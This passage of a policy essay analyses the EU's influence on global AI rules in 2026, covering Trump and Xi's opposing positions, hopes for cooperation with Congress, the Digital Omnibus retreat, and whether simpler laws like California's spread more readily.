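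### Trump, Xi and the new Congress

Trump's position did not soften. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping said AI had to stay under human control. A week earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had described Europe's own reluctance to join an American project. Xi's words are closer to the EU's, but his general call for human control does not commit China to any specific action, and the Chinese labs with some of the strongest downloadable models have not signed the Code.

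The EU put more hope in the American elections. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels was renewing its push for a global pact because Trump was weaker and voters had turned against technology companies. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and would probably recur.

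Benifei, who chairs the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, also called for renewed cooperation with Congress (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election ‘rebuke to Trump’*, 2026). Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, likewise saw potential partners for Europe among the Democrats.

Congress can hold hearings, pass bills if it can overcome a veto, and fund American participation in joint research. But only the president can negotiate a treaty, and ratification needs two thirds of the Senate. A global pact that includes the United States therefore seems unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind. The more realistic gain is a federal law with testing and incident-reporting requirements similar enough to the EU's that labs could use the same documents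 for both.

### Retreat, hostility or incidents

The order of events helps to separate the three causes. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, before the EU had changed any of its AI law, and it still opposed global rules in November 2026. American hostility therefore explains why the American signature was missing at both dates, whatever the EU did with its high-risk rules.

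The incidents explain the change in between. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, completing the retreat on high-risk systems. Within two months, more than 20 governments had asked for mandatory testing of frontier models, citing the incidents as the reason. The Commission found more partners for safety rules after July than before, which suggests that the delay did not badly damage the EU's standing. The retreat did not help the Commission find them. Other governments cared far more about the break-ins than about the timetable for regulating high-risk systems such as CV-sorting software.

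The retreat may still have reduced the EU's influence in ways this evidence doesn't capture. In 2025 the Commission focused its diplomacy on investment and on defending its digital laws against tariffs. It could have promoted the Code, which was finished that summer, as a common standard while California was writing its own law. It is unclear whether this would have influenced California, since most of the ideas in its law were already in SB 1047. South Korea might have been more receptive because it was still working out the details of its law.

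### Does a simpler law travel better?

Some supporters of the competitiveness turn think it increases the EU's influence. According to Soares, Kokalari argued in the October debate that Europe has to be a leader in building the technology if it wants to shape the world's rules for it. The GDPR is evidence against this, because it spread widely although Europe had few large internet companies. Bradford's theory depends on the size of the market, not on who makes the products. Kokalari's argument works better for diplomacy, where countries with leading labs have something to trade, while the EU mainly has access to its customers to offer.

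The legal version of the argument is stronger, because a short law is easier to copy than a long one with missing standards. New York's decision to align with California shows how attractive a short text can be, since companies that already comply in one place have little reason to fight it in another. The rules the American states adopted resemble Article 55 and the Code much more than the rest of the AI Act.

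The argument that simpler rules are more likely to be copied abroad gives little support to the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus left the Act's frontier chapter, which was already short, almost unchanged. Elsewhere it added exemptions, extra dates and a separate route for machinery, which made the high-risk rules lighter for companies but no easier for foreign legislators to copy. If simplicity does help rules spread, the Commission should promote the Code of Practice.

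Enforcing the AI Act would probably do more for the EU's influence than simplifying or delaying it. If the AI Office examines a frontier model and the courts uphold its decision, other governments will have a tested procedure to copy. If a court instead rules that the Act does not cover models still in testing, legislators abroad will have a good reason to prefer California's law, which also covers models that a lab uses only internally.
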